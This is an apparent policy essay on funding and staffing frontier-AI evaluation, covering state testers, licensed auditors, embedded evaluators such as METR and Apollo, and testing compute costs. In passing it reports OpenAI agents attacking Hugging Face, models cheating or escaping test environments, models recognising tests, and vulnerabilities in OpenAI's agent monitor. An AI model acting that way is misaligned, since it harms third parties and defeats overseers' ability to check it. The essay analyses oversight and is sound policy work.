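The states also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless, in Xinhua's summary, the company can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values. If a judge granted this, OpenAI would presumably submit evaluations of its own models, and the states would need someone who could tell whether those evaluations demonstrated alignment. A state without testers can bring such a case but may not be able to enforce the resulting order.

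### Taking the developer's word

Supporters of a federal tester can acknowledge what the attorneys general have achieved and still object that a state without its own tests must rely on what developers tell it. An expert reading a developer's report can spot a weak method, but not a result the company left out. Defenders of state oversight have three replies.

One option is to punish false statements. S.B. 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and general consumer protection law already covers deceptive claims about safety. California is using the general law against OpenAI, alleging that the company misled the public about how securely it tested its models. Penalties should discourage outright lies, but the state still has to discover that a statement was false. OpenAI's alleged deception came to light because the agents attacked another company. Penalties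 for lying also don't cover honest mistakes, such as when a developer tests its model carelessly, finds nothing and accurately reports that it found nothing.

Protecting whistleblowers helps with some of what penalties miss, because employees know how the testing was done. Florida's complaint, for example, alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o a one-week safety evaluation and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. It quotes an employee who said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. No outsider could have learned that from the test scores. But the employee's account appeared in the press in July 2024, nearly two years before Florida sued. A state office that employees knew and trusted might have heard sooner, and could have asked questions while the model was still new.

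A state can also hire experts when it needs them. This works well for a publicly available product, because a university team can buy access and start testing within days. For an unreleased model, experts depend on what the company hands over, and the redacted summaries California received would be of little use to even the best evaluator. A court could order OpenAI to produce more, but that takes time, and Lenhart warns that an attorney general may have only a handful of lawyers to face a company's vast legal team.

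All three replies assume that somebody at the company knows about the danger. OpenAI says it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Until then there was no false statement about the attack to punish, and apparently no employee could have reported it. This is the most serious weakness in the case for relying on expert readers, and reading reports more carefully would not fix it.

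A testing laboratory might not have closed that gap either. The federal centre had an agreement with OpenAI to test models before release, but it was Hugging Face that detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. An outside tester might have noticed that the model tended to cheat or to break out of its test environment, but would not have seen the flaw in OpenAI's own environment without inspecting that too. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. If that is right, the most useful outsider in July would have been someone with access to OpenAI's monitoring records and the expertise to understand them, and no state had such a person inside the company.

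## The case for shared evaluators paid for by developers

Outsiders with that kind of access began work at Anthropic and OpenAI in the last months of 2026, but they come from private research groups. They fit a third view of who should test frontier models, in which Congress or a state would write the rule, developers would pay for the testing, and a separate specialist body would do it and send its findings to every government that could use them.

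Any developer with the money to train a frontier model can also pay to have it tested, and an evaluator outside the civil service can offer salaries closer to those at the developers. States would get expert findings without hiring the experts themselves. However, an evaluator that depends on a company for money or access may be slow to criticise it.

### Three routes for the money

Licensed private auditors would work much like financial auditors. The government would license firms, and each developer would hire and pay one of them to evaluate its models and report to the government. Taxpayers would pay only for the licensing office. But developers could choose their auditor and switch the next year. If one firm required a month of elicitation and another required two days, a developer that hired the less demanding firm would pay less and probably get a more reassuring report. The government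 could limit this problem by setting minimum standards for testing methods or by assigning the auditors itself.

A government can also charge developers a fee and spend it on its own testers, much as New York charges them for its oversight of frontier models. A developer can't fire a public tester whose results it dislikes. However, a handful of companies would supply the whole budget, and each would have a strong interest in lobbying over the budget's size. A federal tester would also still depend on Congress, because the agency needs a law that lets it collect and spend the fees.

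Several states could instead set up a testing body together by adding testers to the association that Lenhart proposes, which could be new or grow out of an existing one. Funding it would be awkward because a finished report costs almost nothing to pass on, so each state has a reason to let the others pay. If twelve states split the cost of a $12 million laboratory equally, any one of them can save $1 million by dropping out and reading the published results. Charging developers would largely remove that temptation, because no state's taxpayers would be paying.

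### Auditor licensing in the Great American AI Act

The federal draft of June 2026 combines licensed auditors with fees. Every large frontier developer would have to retain at least one "independent verification organization" licensed by the federal centre. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the auditor would examine the developer twice a year and whenever the centre's director asked. It would check whether the company complied with the law, judge whether its safety plan adequately addressed catastrophic risks, and report to the director.

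The developer would have to give its auditors sufficient access to company materials, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The centre could revoke an auditor's licence if the auditor lacked independence, used obsolete methods or broke the rules. It could also charge fees to auditors and large developers, in addition to whatever Congress appropriated.

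Under the draft, state attorneys general could choose to receive every audit report, and auditors could refer violations to them. This would have helped California, which had to use subpoenas to learn about OpenAI's incidents and received redacted summaries. A state with two or three experts to read the reports could learn what a qualified outsider had found inside the company. In return, states would temporarily lose much of their power to regulate how developers build models.

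The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the sponsors chose private auditors because they consider them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". That is plausible, since testing methods go out of date quickly and government hiring is slow. But the draft would let the federal centre pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal scale allows, which would remove part of the private firms' advantage. The sponsors' argument about enforcement seems stronger. If state and federal attorneys general can both act on the same report, states can still respond to an audit that finds problems when a federal administration ignores it.

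The auditors would have limited power over the developer. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that a company would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The auditor's duty is to assess the developer's plan and compliance, and it could perhaps do this largely by reading the developer's own test results. It would have more expertise and better access than an ordinary reader of a safety report, but it might still miss a danger that the developer had never looked for.

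The draft would protect auditors from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. Without this protection, few firms would risk being sued over a catastrophe that no insurer would cover. But the threat of a lawsuit helps make ordinary auditors careful. Without that threat, and with developers still choosing their own auditors, the main check on a lax auditor would be the federal centre's willingness to revoke its licence. The centre would need staff who could tell careful audits from careless ones, so the draft would reduce the government's need for testers but not remove it.

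### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have started to bring in outside evaluators without waiting for a law. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published (METR, 2026). Companies offered evaluators more after the attack on Hugging Face. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

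#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR was the first group to get this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

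On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people had spent eleven weeks on this one question. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). No state could have worked this out from public sources, and a subpoena would probably have produced far less information.

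Readers have to take much of the finding on trust, though. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. But METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

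The redactions also applied to governments. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee in Britain, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about them. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. A shared evaluator is of limited use to a government that can read only the public version of its reports. The American draft would be better on this point, because attorneys general who opted in would receive non-public information from the audits.

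#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI named its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company keeps the right to redact confidential information and to ask for delays in publication, though the groups have different jobs and somewhat different terms.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's conditions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain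 how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a method of training by trial and reward, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work.

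Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to study whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce controls the wording of its report and will list what access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. But it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so this restriction could keep from the public the kind of finding that mattered most in July. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but the agreement does not require sharing them with any government.

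Several researchers complained that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to others, that no standards yet existed for such work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

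### Money, staff and access

In the best-documented of these arrangements, the developers do not pay the evaluators. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs, devices and workspace. METR says it relies on donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies, though they give it large amounts of free tokens. It also bars donations from employees of frontier developers. Its donors include the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. A British public body therefore helps fund a group that evaluates American developers, while the American states pay nothing and have access to anything the group publishes.

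Donations avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, and for now they are plentiful. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But donors can lose interest, and no voter or legislature decides which risks they pay to study. A compulsory charge on developers would be steadier. It would also protect evaluators' independence better than a voluntary contract, provided the amount did not depend on the findings and the developer did not choose who received it.

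An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still have conflicts of interest. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that many of them could not lawfully audit Anthropic under the rules for accountants. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job there and turned down an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. These ties are hard to avoid when so few people understand frontier models and the companies being tested want to hire them. Waiting periods before an evaluator may join a developer would help, but they would also make evaluation a less attractive job.

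The shortage of people may be harder to solve than the shortage of money. METR lists 27 technical staff, and its assessment of Anthropic on a single subject took about 27 person-weeks. If a full audit covered ten subjects of that size, twice a year, each developer would need more than eleven full-time evaluators. Five developers would need more than 55, about twice METR's technical staff. Real audits might be narrower, and tools and experience should make later ones quicker. Still, these estimates support the warning from Americans for Responsible Innovation that a market in outside audits would take years to develop. They also strengthen the argument for sharing evaluators, who would run out much sooner if each state required its own audit.

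The most serious objection to voluntary arrangements is that evaluators depend on the company for access, so they have to consider whether criticising it will put that access at risk. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges replies that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot take away. The assessment published in November gives this some support. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, and METR noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to give it.

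A law could fix much of this. If developers had to admit a qualified evaluator, as the Great American AI Act would require, a company could not end an awkward inquiry by ending the contract. It could still cooperate slowly and reluctantly, so the law would need to define adequate access in some detail. That will be easier after a few of these voluntary arrangements have finished.

Outside evaluators can do useful work even under present terms. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but that METR has not verified this.

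Evaluators can be hacked too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The risk grows as evaluators get better access, and a shared evaluator working inside five companies would be a far more attractive target than one that tested public models from its own office.

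Even a well-staffed evaluator with guaranteed access would lack an agreed way to measure some of the dangers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. Developers do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may also have learned to do well on the tests meant to reveal this. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to prove or disprove them. This would partly address the problem by giving auditors something to check, though they might still disagree about what counted as proof.

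### How other industries share technical work

Trahan's office compares its draft to the Clean Air Act, under which the federal government and the states share control of pollution. Nuclear safety and insurance have similar arrangements. In all three fields, the regulated companies pay much of the cost, and most states rely on technical work that they could not easily do alone.

#### Radioactive materials

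Section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1959, lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission transfer to a state its authority over many radioactive materials, such as those that hospitals use to treat cancer and builders use to inspect welds. About 40 states, known as Agreement States, have accepted this authority. They employ their own inspectors and generally charge fees to the hospitals and companies they license. Their rules must be compatible with the federal ones, and the Commission periodically reviews each state's programme and can take the authority back. Agreement States now oversee more than four-fifths of the country's licences for these materials.

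The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept control of nuclear power plants. By law it recovers nearly all of its budget from fees, so the industry largely pays for the inspectors stationed at each plant, but the commission appoints them and a plant's owner cannot remove them. This is probably the best existing model for a developer-funded tester with secure access. A public body can also have conflicts of interest. As Fu and Phillips-Robins recount, the old Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and Congress created an independent regulator after serious accidents at reactors in Idaho and Michigan.

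The division of work between federal and state nuclear inspectors is harder to copy for AI. A radiation source sits in a particular hospital, where a state inspector can visit it. A frontier model is the same in every state, so testing its basic abilities involves little local work that could be handed to states. States could more sensibly inspect how local hospitals, schools or power companies use a model. Evaluators also have no agreed units or legal limits for a model's ability to deceive, as nuclear inspectors do for radiation.

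#### Car emissions

When Congress overrode state emissions standards in 1967, it let California seek waivers to keep its own, because California had acted first. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that carmakers found they could accept two standards but not more. In 1977 Congress added section 177 to the Clean Air Act, which lets other states adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly and give carmakers at least two years' notice.

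Carmakers run and pay for most of the required emissions tests, and they also pay certification fees. The Environmental Protection Agency and California's Air Resources Board check some of the results in their own laboratories. The states that adopted California's standards have therefore not needed their own laboratories. For AI, this suggests that one state with a good testing office could do technical work for many others, and that uniformity may require only limiting the number of standards.

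The Volkswagen case exposed a weakness in this system. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a nonprofit group, measured emissions on real roads and found far more pollution than the certified results implied. California and federal regulators then investigated, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015. The regulators had the laboratories and the legal power, but an outside group found the problem by using a different method. Frontier models raise a similar concern because some show signs of recognising a test without being programmed to.

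The emissions system depends on a numerical standard that other states can copy. California's S.B. 53 has no such number, so a state that copied the law would not gain a pass mark for models. The emissions system also depends on federal permission. In June 2025 the president signed resolutions that cancelled three of California's waivers, and states that had copied the standards covered by those waivers also lost the legal basis for them.

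#### Insurance

Since the McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945, Congress has largely left insurance regulation to the states. The states' chief regulators belong to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose staff do technical work for all of them. Its Securities Valuation Office, for instance, assesses the credit quality of insurers' investments, so each state doesn't need its own team of analysts. Much of the association's income comes from fees that insurers pay to file information.

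States have gone further with life insurance and similar products. More than 40 belong to a compact under which an insurer can submit a product to a joint commission instead of to each state separately. The commission's reviewers check the product against common standards, and their approval lets the insurer sell it throughout the member states. Insurers' filing fees pay for most of the commission's work. The arrangement spares insurers dozens of separate reviews and gives small states access to specialists they could not afford. Each state still enforces the law against insurers that mistreat its residents.

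The insurance commission is the closest of the three precedents to a joint testing body for AI. States could write a common set of evaluations, have one team run them, charge the developers and keep their own power to respond. But the commission examines contracts and calculations that it can require companies to file, using methods that actuaries have refined for generations. An AI evaluator would need far more than filed documents, often including access to a model before its release. Insurance also has many companies to share the cost, whereas only a few companies train frontier models. And Congress deliberately left insurance regulation to the states, while a joint AI body would have to recruit staff and bargain with developers without knowing whether Congress would let the states continue the work.

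## How much computing power a round of testing uses

Computing power is the easiest cost of testing frontier models to estimate, because developers publish their prices and several research groups have published what they spent. A state can afford most tests. The main exceptions are long tests of skills such as hacking, where a thorough round on a single model can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions.

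### What goes into the bill

When a tester uses a model through an API, the cost of a round of testing is:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × setups × tokens per attempt × price per token

Suppose an office tests a model on 100 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each task in each of three setups (combinations of prompts, tools and settings). That makes 3,000 attempts. If an attempt uses 5 million tokens and a million tokens cost $10, each attempt costs $50 and the round costs $150,000. If the tasks are harder and take 100 million tokens per attempt, each attempt costs $1,000 and the round costs $3 million.

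Developers charge one rate for input, the text a model reads, and a higher rate for output, the text it writes. In November 2026, OpenAI charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, and $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol. These prices come from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. Anthropic also charged $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2, the top model in Artificial Analysis' index, according to that company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

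Both developers give a large discount on cached input, meaning text that the model has already read in the same job. Cached input costs $0.40 per million tokens for Astra and about $0.16 for Fable 5.2. The discount matters for AI agents because they take many steps to finish a task. At each step, the software usually sends the model the whole record of the job so far, so most of the tokens are input that the model has already read. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on the finances of construction companies, about 97% of the tokens were input.

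The $10 in the example is therefore on the high side. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* puts the average price of the older GPT-6 Astra at $7.70 per million tokens, assuming that 70% of them are cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. Long agent tasks have a much smaller share of output. When Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.2 through its index, the model processed 28.3 billion input tokens and produced 275 million output tokens, about 1% as many. If nine-tenths of that input came from the cache, the average price was about $1.30 per million tokens, ignoring any fee for storing the text. At that price, the two rounds in the example would cost roughly $20,000 and $400,000. An office that set up its software badly and lost the discount for cached input would pay several times as much.

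### Repeated attempts

A model that fails a task once may succeed the next time, so a tester has to estimate a success rate. The standard error of that estimate is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true success rate and n is the number of attempts. For a model that succeeds 10% of the time, ten attempts give an error of about ±9.5 percentage points, almost as large as the rate itself. A hundred attempts give ±3 points. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts and costs about four times as much.

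Too few attempts can lead an office to underestimate a model. A model with a 10% chance of breaking into a hospital's systems on each attempt will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. An office that saw those ten failures might report that the model could not break in, although a gang that used it for ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of getting in.

An office doesn't need 100 attempts at every task, though. With 100 tasks and ten attempts at each, it has 1,000 attempts per setup, and the error on the average score is less than one point. That is precise enough to compare two models but not to judge one particularly dangerous task, so the office could give the model 100 attempts at just the five tasks that worry it most. In the cheaper version of the example, this would add $67,500 to the bill, whereas 100 attempts at every task would raise the total to $1.5 million. The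 AI Security Institute has released an open-source tool, optstop, that automates this kind of saving by continuing a test where the results are uncertain and stopping it where they are precise or stable enough.

The relevant success rate also depends on who is using the model. In CFAgentBench, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 67% of single attempts but completed only 38% of the tasks correctly in all five attempts. A company using the model for bookkeeping needs consistent results, so it should look at the lower figure. A criminal needs to succeed only once, so an office worried about crime should look at the chance of at least one success, which rises with every attempt.

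### Long tasks and elicitation

The largest uncertainty in the formula is the number of tokens per attempt. Testers usually set a limit, and a model that reaches it fails the attempt. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when the institute raised those limits, about 8% of the tasks in its collection of short hacking exercises were solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

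The institute found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. At $10 per million tokens, one attempt at a billion-token task costs $10,000, so ten attempts at that task with each of three setups would cost $300,000.

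A low token limit can change the conclusion as well as the score. The institute estimates each model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about four hours with 50 million. A state office that could afford only 2.5 million tokens per task would badly underestimate what the model could do, even if it recorded the test results accurately.

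The AI Security Institute kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, while warning that results under this limit understate what models can do. Without the limit, the newest models solved so many of the tasks that the institute could not calculate a time horizon. Tests with a small token limit can show which of two models is better at hacking, but measuring how good the better one is takes a higher limit and harder tasks.

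Extra tokens also help much less in some subjects than in others. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The institute thinks large budgets help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program it wrote. A state can therefore test cheaply whether chatbots give teenagers dangerous medical advice, without missing much.

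Elicitation increases the computing power a round of testing uses in two ways. Each new setup requires another set of attempts, and better setups often let the model work for longer. If every step adds the same amount of text and the software resends the whole record each time, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the tokens. *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests how well models judge scientific ideas, found that raising an agent's limit from 15 messages to 30 or 50 often increased its token use more than proportionally. Caching reduces the extra computing power needed but does not eliminate it.

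A more expensive setup doesn't always perform better. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an essay from April 2026, compares two agents on the same web-browsing tasks. One cost $1,577 and completed 40% of them, while the other cost $171 and completed 42%. The agents used different models and scaffolds, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap. But the essay also cites a $22,000 study in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations. Someone who is good at elicitation can find a strong setup without paying to test dozens of weak ones, so expertise can partly replace computing power.

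An office can also limit its spending in advance. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested security agents using Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, and set a dollar limit on each run, so the results show how many tasks an agent solves for a given amount of money. This suits the question about the gang quite well, since a gang also has a budget. If the gang would spend $200 on attacking one hospital, the office can learn a lot from attempts that cost $200 each. A foreign intelligence service might spend a hundred times as much on a valuable target, and few states could match that over hundreds of attempts.

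Any limit based on an attacker's budget will need regular revision. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. A gang may fairly soon be able to afford an attack that only a government can afford this year, which is a good reason to test at budgets above what the gang has now.

### Published costs

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models through nine tests of coding, web browsing, science and customer service for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which has the best-documented costs of testing agents. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a much smaller exercise, measured how safely agents behaved as everyday assistants. PaperBench, one of the most demanding public tests, requires an agent to reproduce the results of 20 AI research papers. Artificial Analysis maintains an index that combines nine tests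 of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Models attempt some of the tasks once and others three or five times, for a total of about 6,250 attempts, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Test | Design | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| *CFAgentBench* | One model, 40 tasks, five attempts at each | About $57 at Claude Opus 4.8 prices |
| *Risky-Bench* | Seven agents, about 1,000 attempts each | About $1,500 |
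| PaperBench, as priced in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* | One agent, 20 papers, including marking | About $9,500 |
| Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 | One model, nine tests, about 6,250 attempts | At least $15,500 at list prices |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Nine models, nine tests, 21,730 attempts | About $40,000 |

The figure for Fable 5.2 assumes that all of the input came from the cache, so the real cost was higher. If nine-tenths of the input was cached, the run cost about $38,000. The Risky-Bench figure may be too low, because the token counts and prices published with it imply a total of about $2,400. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the costs of 58,197 task records from Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard and warned that inconsistent accounting distorts comparisons between agents. A state that plans its budget from published totals should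 check whether they include cached tokens, marking and failed runs.

The cost of testing has grown quickly. Kapoor and colleagues paid an average of $1.84 per attempt, and each attempt used about 115,000 tokens. Fable 5.2 used about 4.6 million tokens per attempt on the Artificial Analysis index, 40 times as many, even though nearly two-thirds of those attempts were answers to single questions. The technology news site The Decoder reported that in early 2026 the most expensive model on an earlier version of the index was GPT-5.2, at $2,322 for a full run, and that by June a full run with Claude Fable 5 cost $9,940. Artificial Analysis changed the tests during the year, so these prices are not for the same set of tests. But Anthropic cut its price per token between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, so the increase must come from models using far more tokens on each task.

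Testers can spend much less by running a model at a lower effort setting, but this weakens its performance. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting, at $0.98 per task, and 58 at its highest, at $10.04 per task. A state could save about nine-tenths of the cost by using the lowest setting, though it would not be testing the model as a determined attacker would use it.

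None of these tests is a good guide to the cost of evaluating dangerous hacking skills, which Kapoor and colleagues left out. UK AISI's methods allow a rough estimate. The institute used 78 short hacking exercises in its study of token budgets, and it usually makes ten attempts at each task. If every attempt used 50 million tokens, one setup would use 39 billion. That would cost about $390,000 at $10 per million tokens, or about $50,000 with heavy use of the cache. Many attempts would succeed early and use far fewer tokens. The institute's longest simulated attacks would add to the total, as would each extra setup.

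#### Cheaper tests

Researchers have looked for ways to get the same results with fewer runs. For tests made of simple questions, they can often cut the computing power by a factor of 100 or more without changing the ranking of the models. For agents, the best general method cuts it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. That method keeps only the tasks that earlier agents completed 30 to 70% of the time. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes another method, which predicts whether an attempt will succeed and stops it early. The savings could be substantial, since a single pass through one coding test cost over $2,200 for the most expensive of the three models the paper priced.

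These methods suit a company choosing a coding assistant better than a government looking for new dangers. They first drop the tasks that no earlier model could do, which are the ones where a dangerous new ability would show. Stopping unpromising attempts early also risks missing such an ability, because the AI Security Institute found that models solve some of the harder tasks only late in a long run. A state could use these methods to decide which models deserve a full test, as long as it kept a few of the hardest tasks in the reduced version.

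Sharing test records would save money without weakening the test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that developers, universities, auditors and journalists all pay to run the same tests, then publish only a single score, which others can't build on. If one state ran the $150,000 round and shared the full transcripts, other states could spend their money on different tasks.

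#### Time and engineering

Computing power also has to be available quickly. Fable 5.2 took an average of 44 minutes per task on the Artificial Analysis index. At that speed, the 3,000 attempts in the example would take about three months if run one at a time, but less than a day if run 100 at a time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting only days with a model before its release, down from weeks. It also reported that accurate tests of security skills were becoming too expensive to build because bigger tests use ever more computing power.

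Running attempts in parallel takes software that most offices don't have. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of rented virtual machines to cut their testing time from weeks to hours, and had to write the system that managed them from scratch. Before that, setting up one test could take someone a week. They also found a serious bug in one scaffold only after spending a significant amount of money running it, and had to throw out the results. Their software is now free, so a new state office would not have to repeat all of this work, though it should still expect to pay for some runs whose results it can't use.

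### Open-weight models and rented hardware

Testers need to own or rent a lot of memory to run the largest open-weight models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte before it processes any text. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 of them. Machines usually come with eight chips, so the tester needs two machines, with 16 chips in total.

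*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* assumed a rental price of $2.50 per hour for each H100. At that price, the 16 chips cost $40 an hour, or about $6,700 a week. Some open-weight models are larger. Qwen3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis. It would need at least 32 chips, which would cost about $13,400 a week. These figures are rough because actual quotes vary with the length of the contract and the demand for chips.

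A published example suggests that these estimates are about right for a real project. *MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well models operate a Mac, needed 8 to 16 of Nvidia's newer H200 chips for one to two weeks to test several open models on 676 tasks with three scaffolds. At the H100 price, this would cost $3,400 to $13,400, though H200s generally cost somewhat more. The three proprietary models in the same study needed no local hardware.

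An office can often avoid needing its own hardware by paying a hosting company to run the open-weight model. The 200 attempts in CFAgentBench cost between $0.78 and $2.98 per open model. A chart discussed by the software developer Simon Willison shows one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash costing about three cents per task on the Artificial Analysis index. But Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replaced a model with another version without telling their users. Others could use the same name for copies stored at lower precision, which saves memory but may change the answers. If a result might end up in court, a state would want to know exactly which model it had tested, and running its own copy is the surest way to know.

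An office that ran its own copy of the model could also keep its questions secret and test without the developer's filters. Paid API access does not always allow this. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent testers whose results depended heavily on how they scored questions that the model refused. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified test because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed its private questions. A state with secret hacking tasks would likewise have to choose between exposing them and not running the test.

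Hardware is therefore a modest barrier for a state, and it matters mostly when testing models behind the frontier. In October the best open-weight models, which anyone could download, scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the leading model scored 58. CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, could eventually supply machines for testing. Until then, renting machines for a week or two at a time makes more sense than buying chips that would sit idle between tests.

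### Training costs and free access

Testing a model costs far less than training it. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million. The $150,000 round therefore costs 0.15 to 0.3% as much as training, and the $3 million round 3 to 6%. The newest models may well have cost more to train, which would make these shares smaller.

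The comparison is less favourable for tests in which an agent must train models. These tests matter because governments want to know whether AI can speed up AI research. MLE-Bench gives an agent 24 hours on one chip for each of 75 data science competitions, and a single run costs about $5,500. Three runs for each of six models would cost nearly $100,000, which is still small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Testers cannot shorten such a test much without changing what it measures.

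Free access would remove most of the API bill. Developers already give METR large amounts of free tokens, which probably cost the developers less than the list price. With free tokens, a state could afford the $3 million round, and staff time would become the main limit. The state would still have to pay for virtual machines, rented chips and people to read the transcripts, and free tokens would not help it test a model whose developer refused to take part.

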